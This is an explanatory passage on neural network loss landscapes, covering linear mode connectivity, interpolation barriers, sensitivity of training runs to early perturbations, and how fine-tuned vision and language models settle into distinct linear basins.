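Learning can be hard even without bad valleys. Furman and colleagues prove that if a tree tensor network can represent the target, every suboptimal point has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Yet gradient descent cannot learn some of these targets in polynomial time. For ordinary networks, proofs that such paths exist require an extremely large number of neurons. In large networks that fit their training data well, the practical question is usually which of many good solutions a run reaches.

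### What a straight line can show

Researchers usually test whether two trained networks are in the same valley by measuring the interpolation barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between their weights. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected. A group of linearly connected networks is called a linear basin.

Low loss along the straight line between two networks is good evidence that they share a valley. A path out of a valley must climb at least as high as the pass, the lowest point on the rim, so a line that stays below the pass cannot leave the valley. But nobody knows the height of the pass for a real network, so a small barrier along the line is not proof.

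High loss along the straight line between two networks is much weaker evidence that they are in different valleys, because the line can cross a hill inside a single valley, as in the two-weight loss. Many experiments also measure errors on test images, although the valleys are defined by the training loss.

In 2018, groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers. Draxler's method places a chain of points on the straight line between two networks, links them with simulated springs, and moves each point sideways to reduce its loss. Networks joined by such a path may lie on the floor of one long, winding valley. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths usually appear only if two networks share their early training or someone first aligns their neurons.

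### Why runs do not travel along the curved paths

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) offer an explanation for why training runs stay near one end of such a path. They used Draxler's method to join image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the sharpness rose steeply towards the middle.

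Their simple model has the loss g(y)x²/2, where y is the position along the path and x is a displacement across it. Noise of strength D gives x a variance of D/g(y), so the average slope along the path is Dg′(y)/(2g(y)). This pushes y towards flatter places, although the loss is zero all along the path. In the long run, the density of y is proportional to 1/√g(y). (The published formula lacks the factor of 2 in the slope, which makes the effect look stronger.)

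The effects of many steep directions multiply. If 20 directions are each twice as curved in the middle of the path as at its ends, the iterate is about 1,000 times less likely to be at a given point in the middle than at one of the ends. Kramers' formula includes the same effect of width.

Di Carlo and colleagues measured this push by starting networks partway along a path and projecting each SGD update back onto it. The networks returned to the nearer end, even where the loss rose on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches or larger steps, as the model predicts. Without the projection, the networks left the path in other directions, so the experiment shows a force along the path but not where ordinary SGD would go.

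### Equal networks in different places

Two networks can also compute the same function with different parameters. Exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameter vector but not the output. The neurons in a layer of 16 can be ordered in about 2 × 10¹³ ways.

The two-neuron ReLU network shows how the straight-line test can be misleading. Its two global minima differ only in which student neuron matches which teacher vector. If the teacher vectors are perpendicular, then halfway between the minima both student neurons equal the average of the teacher vectors, and the loss is about 0.09. The minima are in separate valleys, as this barrier indicates, but the networks at the two minima compute the same function.

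Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that suitably reordering the neurons of independently trained networks generally makes the networks linearly connected. *BUMP* (2026) reports that the first successful method needed layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals, and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later methods extended the result to other kinds of network, including transformers.

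*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) states that the loss typically rises along a straight line between the original weights, but often stays low after such an alignment. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends the test to independently trained vision transformers and language models, and also allows rotations and other continuous changes that preserve the output. If the conjecture is right, many linear basins that appear different are copies of one another.

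### When copies stop separating

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked when the outcome of a training run becomes insensitive to minibatch noise. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the share of misclassified images at 30 points on the straight line between the two copies' weights. If the highest error on the line was less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two copies, they counted the copies as linearly connected.

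| Network | Images | Training needed before copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Except for the small LeNet, copies made at the very start always separated. The error between them rose to the level of random guessing.

Copies made later have less training left in which to move apart, and this alone could explain the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues reset the step-size schedule and gave every copy a full training run, whatever the value of k. The barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 did not change, so the state of the network at the split must matter.

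The percentages in the table were measured on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 copies stayed connected only from a later point, and Inception-v3 copies never met the criterion in the range examined. The table may therefore understate how long a barrier in the training loss remains between copies of large networks.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with more measurements in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier between the copies almost vanished if they split after two to three epochs. This also happened with a constant step size, so the step-size cuts common later in training cannot explain it.

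Two copies of the network in the same linear basin disagreed on fewer test images than two copies in different basins, and splitting the copies later in training reduced the disagreement further. Training therefore settles the linear basin early, before it settles the exact function the network computes.

Other measurements also suggest that the network changes rapidly during this period. Fort and colleagues tracked the tangent kernel, which measures how similar the gradients of a network's predictions are for different examples. The kernel changed fastest before the barrier vanished, then slowed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most. Copies that shared no early training had different directions and ended in different linear basins, even if they later used the same data order.

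Di Carlo and colleagues found that a bump in curvature remained even between copies of a network that split late enough to have no loss barrier between them. Because of this bump, noise could keep the copies in different regions of the same linear basin.

In all these splitting experiments, the data order differed throughout the rest of the run. A barrier could therefore result from thousands of small disturbances or from extreme sensitivity to one.

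### One changed weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the continuing noise in *The Butterfly Effect* by training pairs of networks with the same starting weights, data order and image changes, using deterministic computations. Without a disturbance, the two copies finished identical. They then repeated the training but disturbed one copy once, at a chosen step.

Their main experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 128. The step size rose to 0.1 during warm-up, the first 2% of training, and then fell steadily. They disturbed the weights either along the gradient of a random minibatch or in a random Gaussian direction, and measured the disturbance relative to the size of the initial weights. At the end of training, they computed the training loss at 11 points between the copies. They repeated each setting three times.

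At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% reliably produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied it to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights and found that changing a single weight was enough. That change is well below the variation from nondeterministic computation on ordinary hardware.

The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when applied after only 125 steps, which is 0.5% of training or about a third of an epoch. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% still produced a barrier. In the experiment by Frankle and colleagues, ResNet-20 needed about 2,000 steps before differences in data order stopped separating the copies. So a network seems to become robust to one tiny change well before it becomes robust to continuing noise, although the two studies used somewhat different training settings.

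The direction of the disturbance hardly mattered at the start, since Gaussian disturbances and those along a minibatch gradient both produced high barriers. Later, the copies withstood Gaussian disturbances better than equally large ones along a minibatch gradient. Training moves the weights along minibatch gradients, so robustness to random changes can overstate robustness to actual training noise.

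### What changes the sensitivity

A warm-up ten times as long made training more stable, and so did a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two helped further, but disturbances at the start of training still produced barriers. Training was less stable with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, than with SGD.

The evidence on how batch size and weight decay affect stability is unclear. The main text of *The Butterfly Effect* says that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but its appendix says the opposite about both.

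Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of the separated copies using a standard method that matches neurons with similar weights, but the barriers remained as high as before. They acknowledge that a better method might succeed. But the outputs of the last hidden block also became less similar as the barrier grew, and reordering neurons cannot cause that. The copies therefore seem to have learned different functions, although their accuracy was similar.

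A simple linear theory predicts that the distance between copies grows exponentially along directions where the curvature is negative or above 2/η. Measured over training, neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the curves for different sizes of disturbance were almost indistinguishable. A brief burst of exponential growth that soon levelled off could still fit this pattern, but exponential growth at a constant rate could not.

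With the data order fixed, each start leads to exactly one destination, so the single-weight result means that starts leading to different linear basins lie extremely close together. This may be because most random starts lie near a boundary even under gradient flow, as in the packings of many disks, or because large steps fold the space. The benefit of a longer warm-up suggests that step size matters. Repeating the experiment with much smaller steps and the full gradient would distinguish the two explanations, but Kwok and colleagues did not try this.

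### Fine-tuning vision models

Fine-tuning continues training from a pretrained network, usually on a new task. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues reported in 2020 that vision models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed linearly connected, while models trained from scratch did not, even when they started from the same random weights.

Kwok and colleagues tested this with single disturbances. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned pairs of copies on CIFAR-10. With the most heavily pretrained weights, disturbances of up to 1% left a barrier that rounded to zero. Yet the copies ended about 39 apart after the smallest disturbance and about 40 apart after one a thousand times larger. Distance alone therefore does not show whether two runs have reached different linear basins.

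The stability comes from pretraining. When fine-tuning began from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers were similar to those seen when training from scratch. Stability also depends on the tasks. Pretraining on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 was less stable than the reverse.

### Language models that follow different rules

Copies of a language model can reach different valleys during fine-tuning. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined many copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that differed only in their data order and in the random starting weights of a small output layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but they fell into distinct groups. Loss was low along the straight line between the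 weights of two models in the same group and high along the lines between groups.

Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of models. This measure detects a bump that the ordinary barrier can miss when the loss also dips elsewhere on the line. They then grouped the models by these values and tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts.

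Models in the smaller group relied on shared words. They tend to conclude that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat", because the main words are the same. Models in the larger group took account of grammatical structure and did better on these examples, but they also used a shortcut, accepting a statement if it formed a complete grammatical part of the first sentence.

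The grouping predicted performance on the word-overlap test much better than sharpness did. Models that judged whether two questions mean the same thing split in a similar way, and one group handled changes in word order better. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, models outside the main group were extremely rare.

Juneja and colleagues followed models during fine-tuning on the question task to test whether these groups were different stages of the same learning process. Some models near the edge of the smaller group drifted towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to its centre. More training therefore did not generally move a model from one rule to the other.

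They also tried to align the neurons within each attention head across runs, and the best match left the neurons in their original order. The groups are therefore probably not reordered copies of each other, which their different answers on the test sentences also suggest. The evidence links linear basins to rules of generalization but does not prove that the barrier causes the difference, since early learning could lead a run to both a rule and a region of the loss. They also measured the barriers mainly on held-out sentences, although the measure still predicted generalization when computed on the training loss.

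The separation can make it harder to combine two models by averaging their weights, a common technique. If the models lie on opposite sides of a barrier, their average can land on top of it. Juneja and colleagues suggest that this may explain why averaging works less well for text classifiers than for image classifiers.

### Longer pretraining and larger language models

Longer pretraining does not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from the MultiBERT set, using checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, the longest pretraining led to the largest barriers between runs. On one of those two, judging whether a sentence answers a question, it also led to the best accuracy after fine-tuning, at 91% compared with 84% for the shortest. Runs can therefore end in different valleys even when training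 succeeds.

The pattern also appeared when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Checkpoints from later in its pretraining, which covered 3 trillion tokens, led to higher barriers. Similarly, a vision transformer with additional training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as one without it. The researchers speculate that long pretraining fits a model too closely to its original data, which makes it brittle when the task changes. They averaged only two runs per setting, so the pattern needs more testing.

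The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint typically stay in the same basin because fine-tuning changes the weights relatively little.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained copies of the same starting model with two very different methods. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients, while evolution strategies tries random changes to the weights and favours those that score well. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the two trained models, and some intermediate models were more accurate than either.

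This result suggests that a model can stay in the same linear basin even when the training method changes. But the test measured accuracy at only three points between the endpoints, and accuracy can stay level while the loss rises. Juneja and colleagues found their groups by using a more sensitive measure on many pairs of runs, and no one has yet run a comparable test on large language models.
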